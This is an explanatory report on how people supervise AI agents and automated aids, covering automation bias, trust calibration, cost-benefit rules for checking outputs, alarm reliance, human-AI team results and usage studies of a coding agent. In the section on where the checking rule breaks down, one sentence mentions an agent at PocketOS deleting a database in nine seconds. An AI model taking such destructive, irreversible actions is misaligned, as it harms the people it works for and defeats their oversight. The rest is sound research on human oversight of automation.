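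Further experiments suggested that the extra targets worked because they made targets seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often among the extra pictures. Eye tracking showed that people favoured objects that resembled the added targets, but did not inspect more objects overall. If this carries over to other kinds of checking, planting wrong merges among the agent's proposals would help its supervisor notice real wrong merges, but would do little to help her notice a wrongly deleted account.

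These experiments suggest that a supervisor who overlooks an agent's rare error in a study of automation might have missed it just as easily in the work of a colleague who made equally few mistakes. Missing it may not mean that she trusted the agent too much.

### When an answer is hard to verify

If complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, a person with only one task should be fairly safe from it. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested this idea in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review of experiments in which people made errors while using automation. They included only experiments in which participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, including six from health care. The reviewers noted whether participants had several tasks and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's answer.

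Automation bias also appeared in experiments with a single task, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, where the answers were difficult to verify. Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias seems to depend on how much mental effort a decision takes, whether from several tasks or one demanding task. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions fit this pattern, because they had one task and no quick way to check a rating.

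The review shows an association, but the evidence for it is uneven. The studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group without automation. Tasks that are hard to verify are usually also hard to do, so people may follow the aid because they doubt their own answer. This could be sensible if the aid is right more often than they are.

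*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment by Lyell and others, found no effect of complexity. Participants prescribed medicines with software that warned them of possible errors. They missed errors that the software failed to flag, and on average more than half of them acted on a wrong warning. They made both mistakes about as often on simple tasks as on complex ones, with or without interruptions. Complexity may have had no effect because the complex prescriptions took longer to write but were no harder to check, for instance if a drug reference gave a clear answer in both cases. Participants made far fewer errors when the warnings were correct, so the software was useful despite the bias.

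How hard it is to check a system's work matters more as the system takes on more complex tasks. Suppose the customer agent makes 600 changes an hour. If they are all phone number corrections that take ten seconds each to compare with the customer's email, the supervisor can check 360 an hour, or 60 per cent. If they are all merges that take five minutes each to verify, she can check 12, or 2 per cent. She may be just as attentive when checking merges, but she never sees most of the errors in them.

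Checking takes more work when later steps depend on earlier ones. To verify a sales total that the agent calculated at step 100, the supervisor may have to check which customers it included at step 20 and which records it merged before that. A total based on a wrong merge can look plausible. The supervisor can check a phone number against the email, but the only complete check of a long analysis may be to redo it, which is the work the company uses the agent to avoid.

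Fluent writing by AI models may make their wrong answers even harder to recognise. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language suggests more certainty than an answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses when they used a leading language model. The trial shows that the bias extends to language models, but not that fluent writing causes it.

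A supervisor's past checks can also mislead her about where errors are likely. If she mostly verifies phone numbers because they are quick to check, she will find very few errors and may conclude that the agent is reliable. But its errors may be concentrated in the merges, which are harder for the agent and take her thirty times as long to check.

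## How users' trust and reliance change with experience

A supervisor can't recheck everything an agent does and rarely knows in detail how it works, so she decides what to check based partly on how much she trusts it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex to understand completely and the situation calls for responses that no procedure covers. Relying on trust helps the supervisor only if her trust matches what the agent can do.

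### What trust rests on

In Lee and See's model, people base their trust on a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. For example, the supervisor of an agent that merges customer records might know that 98 per cent of last month's merges were right (performance), that the agent matches customers by email address (process), and that its developers meant it for cleaning up mailing lists (purpose).

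A supervisor who understands an agent's process and purpose can anticipate errors that haven't happened yet. Because the agent matches email addresses, it may merge the records of a married couple who share one. Its developers had mailing lists in mind, so they may have tolerated errors that would be serious in billing. Trust also tends to be more stable when it rests on some combination of past results, process and purpose. If the supervisor knows only the agent's past results, a bad week removes her one reason to trust it. But if she also knows that a wrong setting caused the errors, she has a reason to trust the agent again once someone corrects the setting.

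Researchers disagree about the order in which people acquire these grounds for trust. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported that operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant began with faith in the automation and only later judged it by how dependable and predictable it was. Lee and See explain that new users haven't yet seen how the system performs but have often read what it is for. However, when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's model doesn't depend on a fixed order, because in it trust develops from whatever information people have.

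### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See propose three tests of good trust. Calibration is how well trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust differs between the system's functions (functional specificity) and from one moment or situation to another (temporal specificity).

Suppose 80 per cent of the agent's changes are phone number corrections, of which it gets 99 per cent right, and the rest are merges, of which it gets 80 per cent right. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. A supervisor who expects 95 per cent accuracy overall is well calibrated, but if she expects the same accuracy for both kinds of change, her trust has low functional specificity. She overestimates the agent's accuracy on merges by 15 percentage points and will probably check too few of them.

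If an update raises the agent's accuracy on merges from 80 to 95 per cent, but a user's estimate of that accuracy rises only from 85 to 87, her trust has poor resolution. She trusted the agent slightly too much before the update and too little afterwards. Temporal specificity matters when the agent works well on most days but fails for an hour after someone renames a column. Her trust should drop for that hour, but it won't if she bases it on the agent's long-term average.

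People can judge how far to trust each function of a system when the system makes clear that the functions are separate. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers. This is probably harder with an AI agent, because the same language model reads the emails, matches the records and writes the new values. The supervisor may not be able to tell which function caused an error, or whether the others have the same weakness.

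### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes over time in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could control the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. According to Lee and See, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually, but not fully, even when the automation became reliable again.

A first-order differential equation can describe such gradual changes. In its simplest form,

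dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ,

where T is trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if current performance continued, and τ is the time it takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance. Suppose the supervisor's trust is 80 on a scale of 100, a fault lowers T* to 40, and τ is ten runs. Her trust will be about 55 after ten runs and 45 after twenty. During those runs she trusts the agent more than its performance warrants, and after a repair the delay works the other way. In Lee and Moray's 1994 work, a time-series equation accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation.

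Bad experiences seem to affect trust more than good ones, whereas the equation, with a single τ, makes trust rise as fast as it falls. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed, and whether they had seen it fail before. Failures had a stronger effect than correct recommendations on trust, complacency and automation bias. Giving failures more weight can be reasonable, because when failures are rare, one failure is more informative than one success. If an agent fails in 1 per cent of runs when it works properly and in 10 per cent when something is wrong, one failure multiplies the odds of a fault by ten, while one success lowers them by only about 9 per cent.

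Recovery may also be incomplete because people who switch to manual control no longer see how the automation performs. An operator who runs a pump by hand can't observe that its automatic controller now works. Lee and See describe this as a feedback loop, in which people don't use a system they distrust and so have little chance to learn that it has improved. Two supervisors who start with slightly different levels of trust may therefore end up with one delegating every merge and the other doing them all by hand.

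How easily a user can escape this loop depends on what the system automates. If an agent only flags duplicates, the supervisor can keep it running while she makes her own decisions, then compare its answers with hers. If the agent also merges records, she can learn how well it merges them only by letting it do so, at least on a copy of the database.

Trust can also grow too much. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Operators who monitor a system less see fewer of its faults, so their trust may keep growing even if the faults continue.

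The predictability of a fault can affect trust more than its size. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can learn to compensate for a constant fault, and people will rely on a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand. An agent that always swaps the day and month in American dates may therefore keep more of its supervisor's trust than one that makes the same number of errors at random.

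When a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance warrants. But people who expect a system to be perfect may stop using it when they discover that it isn't. Some studies suggest that trust drops rapidly once reliability falls below a certain level. Their estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent, so probably no single threshold holds across systems.

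### Confidence in oneself

People also weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence, and their choices between manual and automatic control, through four experiments with a simulated plant.

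The same error can therefore affect users differently. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, researchers based the automation on the participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves.

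A supervisor may judge her agent's accuracy correctly and still make the wrong choice about whether to rely on it. Suppose she knows that the agent gets 94 per cent of merges right. She believes she gets 97 per cent right, but she actually gets 90. She will do the merges herself and make ten errors per hundred, where the agent would have made six. Feedback about the agent won't correct this decision, because she has misjudged her own accuracy.

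### Why easy errors cost more trust

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether people lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails at something they find easy. Participants used an aid to look for targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the other, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they had most to gain from help.

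This is a reasonable way to judge a colleague, because people tend to find the same things easy. Someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do the company's accounts. But a machine's strengths may be very different from a person's. For example, Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks found that those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than those that take 2 minutes.

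Suppose the customer agent gets 95 per cent of merges right and the supervisor 85 per cent, but the agent sometimes misreads a date that she would never get wrong. If she sees a few wrong dates and takes over the merges, the expected number of wrong merges in a batch of 200 rises from 10 to 30. Conversely, after the agent has resolved several merges that baffled her, she may stop checking the dates because they look too simple to get wrong.

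An error on an easy task can still be a valid warning about other tasks. A wrong date might mean that the agent is reading a damaged file, which would make its merges less accurate too. The supervisor could check this by comparing samples of merges from runs with and without date errors. If the merges are equally accurate in both, the date errors are a reason to check dates but nothing else.

### How well people can judge reliability

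People notice some errors more easily than others, which can distort their estimates of how reliable a system is. The supervisor sees at once that 31 February is wrong, but a wrong merge can look plausible. If the agent makes ten errors of each kind and she notices nine wrong dates and two wrong merges, she will count 11 errors instead of 20 and conclude that dates are the agent's main weakness.

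*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (Human Factors, March 2026) varies how much experience people have with a decision aid and how noticeable the aid's errors are, then assesses the sensitivity and calibration of their reliability estimates. Sensitivity corresponds to what Lee and See call resolution. A user can have sensitivity without calibration, or the reverse. For example, she might recognise that this month's version of an agent is better than last month's but rate both ten points too low. Skitka's students were also poorly calibrated, underestimating their aid's accuracy.

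More experience should help users notice when an aid becomes less reliable, but even someone who counts every error needs many decisions to detect a small decline. If an aid's reliability falls from 90 to 85 per cent without warning, the expected number of errors over 100 decisions rises only from 10 to 15. A user who reports a problem at 15 or more errors will miss this decline 46 per cent of the time, and will raise a false alarm 7 per cent of the time when reliability has not changed. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75 or 90 per cent reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 per cent. A user who fails to report such a loss within 100 decisions may have too little evidence.

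Trust ratings also don't fully predict what people do after an error. False alarms may lead people to doubt an aid's warnings, while misses may lead them to doubt that all is well when it gives no warning. People could therefore give two aids the same trust rating but respond to them quite differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) examine how an imperfect aid's bias towards one kind of error affects both trust and dependence in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision Avoidance Task*.

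Slides published by the National Academies summarise research that found a positive but often low correlation between trust in automation and actual dependence on it. Researchers therefore have to observe people's behaviour to find out how their reliance changes.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, between late 2025 and early 2026. Users must approve each action by default, but they can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions.

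Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic concludes that people begin by approving each action and later let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic also studied individual tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The second explanation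 is a guess, because Anthropic could not measure users' experience on the API. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, they exclude any review of the finished work that people did outside the recorded interaction.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

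Such questions can replace some supervision, but only for problems the agent recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. If it is confident about a wrong merge, it won't ask, and the user has to notice the error. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer agents were not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures.

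### Smarter supervision or growing complacency?

Anthropic takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, because someone who knows where the agent tends to go wrong can ignore its routine actions and watch the risky ones. Their trust would then be more functionally specific. A willingness to trust automation also doesn't necessarily make people careless. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19 per cent for those who scored low.

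The same figures would also fit growing complacency. Users who have seen hundreds of successful sessions may switch on automatic approval and look only when the agent is obviously stuck. An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step.

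The increase in interruptions may also result from the change in settings. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one when the agent proposes it, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose a new user rejects ten actions and interrupts five times in 100 turns. Later she switches on automatic approval and interrupts nine times in 100 turns. Her interruptions have almost doubled, but she now steps in nine times instead of 15. Longer turns would also raise the number of interruptions per turn, because they contain more actions that might prompt one.

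It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. In a group of 100 new users, for example, 20 might always approve automatically and 80 never. If 50 of the 80 then stopped using the product and everyone else stayed, the share using automatic approval would double to 40 per cent without anyone changing their habits.

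The main obstacle is that the published data don't show how many errors there were to catch. Suppose each interruption stops one error and no turn contains more than one. If 10 turns in 100 contain errors, increasing interruptions from five to nine per 100 turns raises the share of errors caught from 50 to 90 per cent. But if experienced users take on harder tasks and 30 turns in 100 contain errors, nine interruptions catch only 30 per cent.

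Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. The company interprets this as people giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results with less need to intervene. That may well be right, since success rose. But more intervention can indicate good supervision in other settings, so intervention counts are hard to interpret without a measure of the errors that went uncorrected.

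Deciding between the two readings would require a study that follows the same people over time, gives them comparable tasks with known errors, and records both what they check and what they catch. The study would also need to cover work other than programming, because programmers can run and test code before release and so can often find an error without having watched the agent make it. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approving every action may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it.

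### Expertise and success

Experience with an agent is different from expertise in the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked the agent to verify, and whether she corrected the agent or it corrected her. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules an accounting script must enforce, while an experienced programmer using a language for the first time can count as a beginner.

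A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence of this, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was firm evidence of a problem, such as an error message or repeated attempts.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
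| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. For the customer database, this suggests choosing a supervisor who understands the records and the company's rules, even if she can't program.

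A prompt from an expert also set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice. Users who allowed long stretches of unsupervised work were more likely to succeed, so such stretches are not by themselves a sign of carelessness. Experts may give clearer instructions, notice sooner that a result is wrong or choose tasks that suit the agent.

The study can't establish that expertise caused the success. The expertise rating depends partly on how the session went, because a user whose agent keeps correcting her looks less expert, and such sessions may also be more likely to fail. Experts may also ask for tests more often, which provides the evidence needed to verify success. The extra tests could inflate the gap in verified success, but they would explain less of the gap in partial success or in giving up.

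A verified success can also contain an error that nobody noticed. If the agent wrote a script that mistakenly merges the records of married couples who share an email address, the tests could pass and a novice could say she was satisfied. An expert who thought of that case would ask the agent to fix the script, which might make her session look more troubled. Expertise could therefore help more in catching hidden errors than these success rates suggest, but Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work after the sessions ended.

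## How much to rely on a system and when to check it

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the probability q that an output is wrong, the loss L if an error gets through, the probability d that a check catches the error, and the cost c of checking. On average a check prevents a loss of q × d × L, so it pays for itself when

q × d × L > c.

Suppose the customer agent gets 5 per cent of jobs wrong and an uncaught error costs the company $2,000. A check takes the supervisor half an hour, worth $30, and catches 60 per cent of errors. It prevents an average loss of $60 per job, so she should check. An upgrade then cuts the error rate to 1 per cent. A check now prevents an average loss of only $12, so she should stop. The company then gives the agent larger jobs, in which an error costs $20,000. The average loss prevented rises to $120, so she should start checking again.

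| | Error rate (q) | Loss (L) | Average loss a check prevents | Cost (c) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, small jobs | 5% | $2,000 | $60 | $30 | Yes |
| New agent, small jobs | 1% | $2,000 | $12 | $30 | No |
| New agent, large jobs | 1% | $20,000 | $120 | $30 | Yes |

A more capable agent therefore doesn't always need less checking. A check is worth doing when the error rate q is above c/(d × L), which is 2.5 per cent for the small jobs and 0.25 per cent for the large ones. If the stakes rise tenfold, the error rate has to fall tenfold before she can stop checking. Larger jobs may also be harder for the agent, which raises q again, and harder to verify, which raises c and lowers d.

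### How long to check, and who bears the loss

The supervisor also has to decide how long a check should take. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume that longer checks catch more errors but with diminishing returns. One of their formulas makes the chance of detection 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time spent and τ depends on the checker's skill. If 30 minutes catches 60 per cent of errors, τ is about 33 minutes. At a cost of $1 a minute, the best length for a check is

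t = τ × ln(qL/τ),

or no check at all if qL is less than τ. This gives 37 minutes for the old agent, none for the new agent on small jobs, and about an hour for the new agent on large ones.

Huang and colleagues show that small differences in checking skill can lead to very different behaviour. If a $30 check would catch 31 per cent of the old agent's errors, it prevents an average loss of $31 and is always worth making. If it would catch 29 per cent, it prevents an average loss of only $29 and is never worth making. It could therefore be rational for one supervisor to check everything while another of almost equal skill checks nothing.

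A supervisor may also bear only part of the loss. If an error costs the company $2,000 but causes her only $500 worth of trouble, checking the old agent's work saves her $15 and takes $30 worth of effort. She will skip a check that the company would want her to make. In the model, a better AI system can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they delegate more and check less than the employer would like. Huang and colleagues prove this for a rational worker with no bias towards automation, but they did not test whether real workers behave this way.

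*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of maze solving. In one, 114 people had help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong, and they accepted its wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned them more money. A company could therefore get supervisors to check more by rewarding them for the errors they prevent, as well as by asking them to be careful.

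The rule compares checking with not checking, but doesn't address whether to give the agent the job. The company loses an average of $200 on each unchecked large job. If the supervisor could do the job herself for less, counting her time and her own mistakes, the company should have her do it.

### The error rate for the task at hand

q should be the error rate for the kind of task in question. The agent described earlier gets 1 per cent of phone number corrections and 20 per cent of merges wrong, which averages 4.8 per cent across all its changes. If an error costs $500, and a check costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of errors, the average rate would justify checking every change. For 100 changes, 20 of them merges, this would cost $1,000 and prevent $1,440 of losses, a net gain of $440. Checking only the merges would cost $200 and prevent $1,200 of losses, a net gain of $1,000.

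A quick test of each output can narrow this down further. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the best policy for combining a cheap check that scores every answer with a more expensive one that can settle whether the answer is right. The policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and use the expensive check on the rest. Suppose the score is the true probability that a merge is right, accepting a wrong merge costs $2,000, rejecting a right one costs $200 in repeated work, and the expensive check costs $30. The supervisor should then accept merges that score above 98.5 per cent, reject those below 15 per cent and check the rest. This works only if the scores are well calibrated and differ between right and wrong merges.

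### Where the rule breaks down

Often nobody knows the error rate, q. For the large jobs, the supervisor can stop checking once q is below 0.25 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it is, she would need to check about 1,200 jobs in a row without finding an error, or about 2,000 if her checks catch only 60 per cent of errors. By then the company may have switched to a new version of the agent. While q is uncertain, each check also helps her estimate it, so early checks are worth more than the rule implies.

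The rule is also a poor guide to catastrophic losses. If an error would cost $50 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a check that catches 60 per cent of such errors is worth $30. If the chance is actually one in 100,000, the check is worth $300, and no affordable test could show which probability is right. Averages also make most sense for losses that a company can absorb many times over. A company that goes bankrupt after its first error has no later savings to offset the loss. If the damage is irreversible, the check has to come before the action. When an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, as at PocketOS, reading the log afterwards has a d of zero because it comes too late to prevent the deletion.

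A check that isn't worthwhile when errors are independent can become worthwhile when they share a cause. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of records wrong, each wrong record costs $2,000, and a run covers 1,000 records. Checking a record costs $30 and has a 60 per cent chance of catching an error in it. If the errors are independent, checking one record prevents an average loss of only $12. But if 99 runs in 100 are perfect and every record in the other run is wrong, perhaps because the agent misread a column, the error rate is still 1 per cent, but each failure costs $2 million. Checking one record before the changes take effect then prevents an average loss of $12,000.

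A check can also be useless if it fails for the same reasons as the agent. For example, a second copy of the agent reviewing the merges may misread the same column. The supervisor should therefore estimate d from how well the check catches this agent's errors, not from how well it works in general.

### Acting on an alarm and resting on its silence

Many systems decide for the user what deserves attention. For example, an agent might flag only the merges it finds doubtful. Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance", more narrowly than usual, to mean taking no action because there is no alarm. The supervisor shows high compliance if she holds back every flagged merge and high reliance if she lets the unflagged ones through unexamined.

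How much people should rely on an alarm, and how often they should check it, depends on the alarm's quality and on how common the problem is. The alarm in Schuler's (2024) dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, caught 80 per cent of threats and went off in 40 per cent of cases with no threat. The table shows how its value changes with the frequency of threats.

| | Threat in 10% of cases | Threat in 50% of cases |
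|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are right | 18% | 67% |
| Silences that are right | 96% | 75% |

In principle, false alarms should make people less likely to act on alarms (compliance), and misses should make them less likely to trust the system's silence (reliance). Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which people did another task alongside the automated one, broadly supports this. When the share of alarms that were correct was 10 percentage points higher, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often. When the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher, they accepted silence without checking about 9 points more often.

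The two effects aren't completely separate. Schuler describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which an alarm prone to misses reduced only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Repeated false alarms may convince people that the whole system is poor. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, people reacted more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Unchecked compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90 to 70 per cent, but reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent.

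When people could look at the evidence behind an alarm, they checked it more often as the alarm became less reliable. They switched from mostly following the alarm to mostly checking the evidence when the share of alarms that were right fell to about 70 per cent, or the share of silences that were right fell to about 60 per cent. These figures are not a general standard, because very few of the studies measured checking and the best switching point depends on the stakes.

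Schuler then compared people's behaviour with a version of the checking rule. In the experiment, 125 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an alarm warned of threats in a set of images. They could follow the alarm, ignore it or switch screens to look at the images. A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points, but students lost an average of 3.97 points on the joystick task when they looked. Looking would have raised their scores only if a decision made without looking had more than a 79 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance was never that high, because students could ignore an alarm that was usually false. The best strategy was to follow alarms if most were right, ignore them if most were wrong, and always assume there was no threat when the alarm was silent.

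The students checked far more than this. In the group whose alarms were right 67 per cent of the time, they looked at the images after 65 per cent of alarms in the first quarter of the experiment and 44 per cent in the last. In the group whose silences were right 96 per cent of the time, they were still checking a third of the silences at the end. They received feedback after every trial, so they didn't need to check to find out how good the alarm was. Some may have disliked guessing. How much students lost by looking is only an estimate, because they chose when to look, but the results balance the research on complacency by showing that people can also check too much.

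### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often a user agrees with a system doesn't show whether she relies on it appropriately, because she may agree with its mistakes. Researchers therefore ask people to answer first, show them the AI system's advice, and let them change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

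| | The advice is right, the user's first answer wrong | The advice is wrong, the user's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| User switches to the advice | Correct reliance on AI | Over-reliance |
| User keeps her answer | Under-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two rates summarise the table: how often the user switches when the advice is right, and how often she keeps her own answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always rejects it does the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a simpler measure, the switch fraction, as the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. This measure counts good and bad switches together.

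Suppose two supervisors each disagree with the agent 100 times. In each set of 100, the agent is right 70 times and the supervisor 30 times.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the agent is right | 63 of 70 (90%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Keeps her answer when the agent is wrong | 24 fewer than 30, or 6 (20%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Switch fraction | 87% | 55% |
| Right answers in the end | 69 | 73 |

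Supervisor B is much better at telling good advice from bad and gets more answers right. But if the agent were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements and neither supervisor changed their habits, A would get about 87 right and B about 71. Accepting all of the agent's advice would get 95 right. Telling good advice from bad is therefore not enough, because the right level of reliance also depends on how often the agent is right.

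For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the system's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures show how much people rely on advice, but that it is harder to judge whether they should have. All these methods also leave out cases where the user and the system initially make the same mistake, because the two don't disagree.

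Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring how much people rely on a system. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In the one study that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

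The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
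| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI system. People who could hardly spot a fake review themselves had little basis for rejecting the system's answer. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations of people and AI, so poor judgment about when to overrule could easily cancel the benefit of a better system.

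Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments predate today's generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Even with these more capable systems, they still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

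The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI system alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small. Still, two analyses with almost no studies in common found results in the same direction. In the newer one, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

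These averages aren't a case for removing people from every task that AI does better. The experiments measured qualities such as accuracy and speed, and a small loss of average accuracy may be worth accepting if the person prevents a rare disaster. But they do expose a cost that the checking rule leaves out, which is that a checker can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If this happens to a share f of right answers and costs K each time, a check is worth making only when

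q × d × L > c + (1 − q) × f × K.

For the old agent on small jobs, a check costs $30 and prevents $60 in losses. If the supervisor also changes 2 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones, at $2,000 each, the cost of a check rises by $38 to $68, which is more than it saves. To find out whether this happens, the company would have to measure the agent alone, the supervisor alone and the two together on the same sample of jobs.

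### What helps people rely on a system appropriately

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on ways to bring users' trust into line with what a system can do. The methods include training and information about reliability before use, confidence displays and explanations during use, and feedback on results afterwards. Findings were mixed for most methods. None of the studies took place in the field, and few recruited experts.

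**Confidence displays** are meant to get users to check the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested one with 400 people, who answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had chosen so that it was right about half the time on the reasoning questions. For some participants, the display highlighted words the model had given a low probability.

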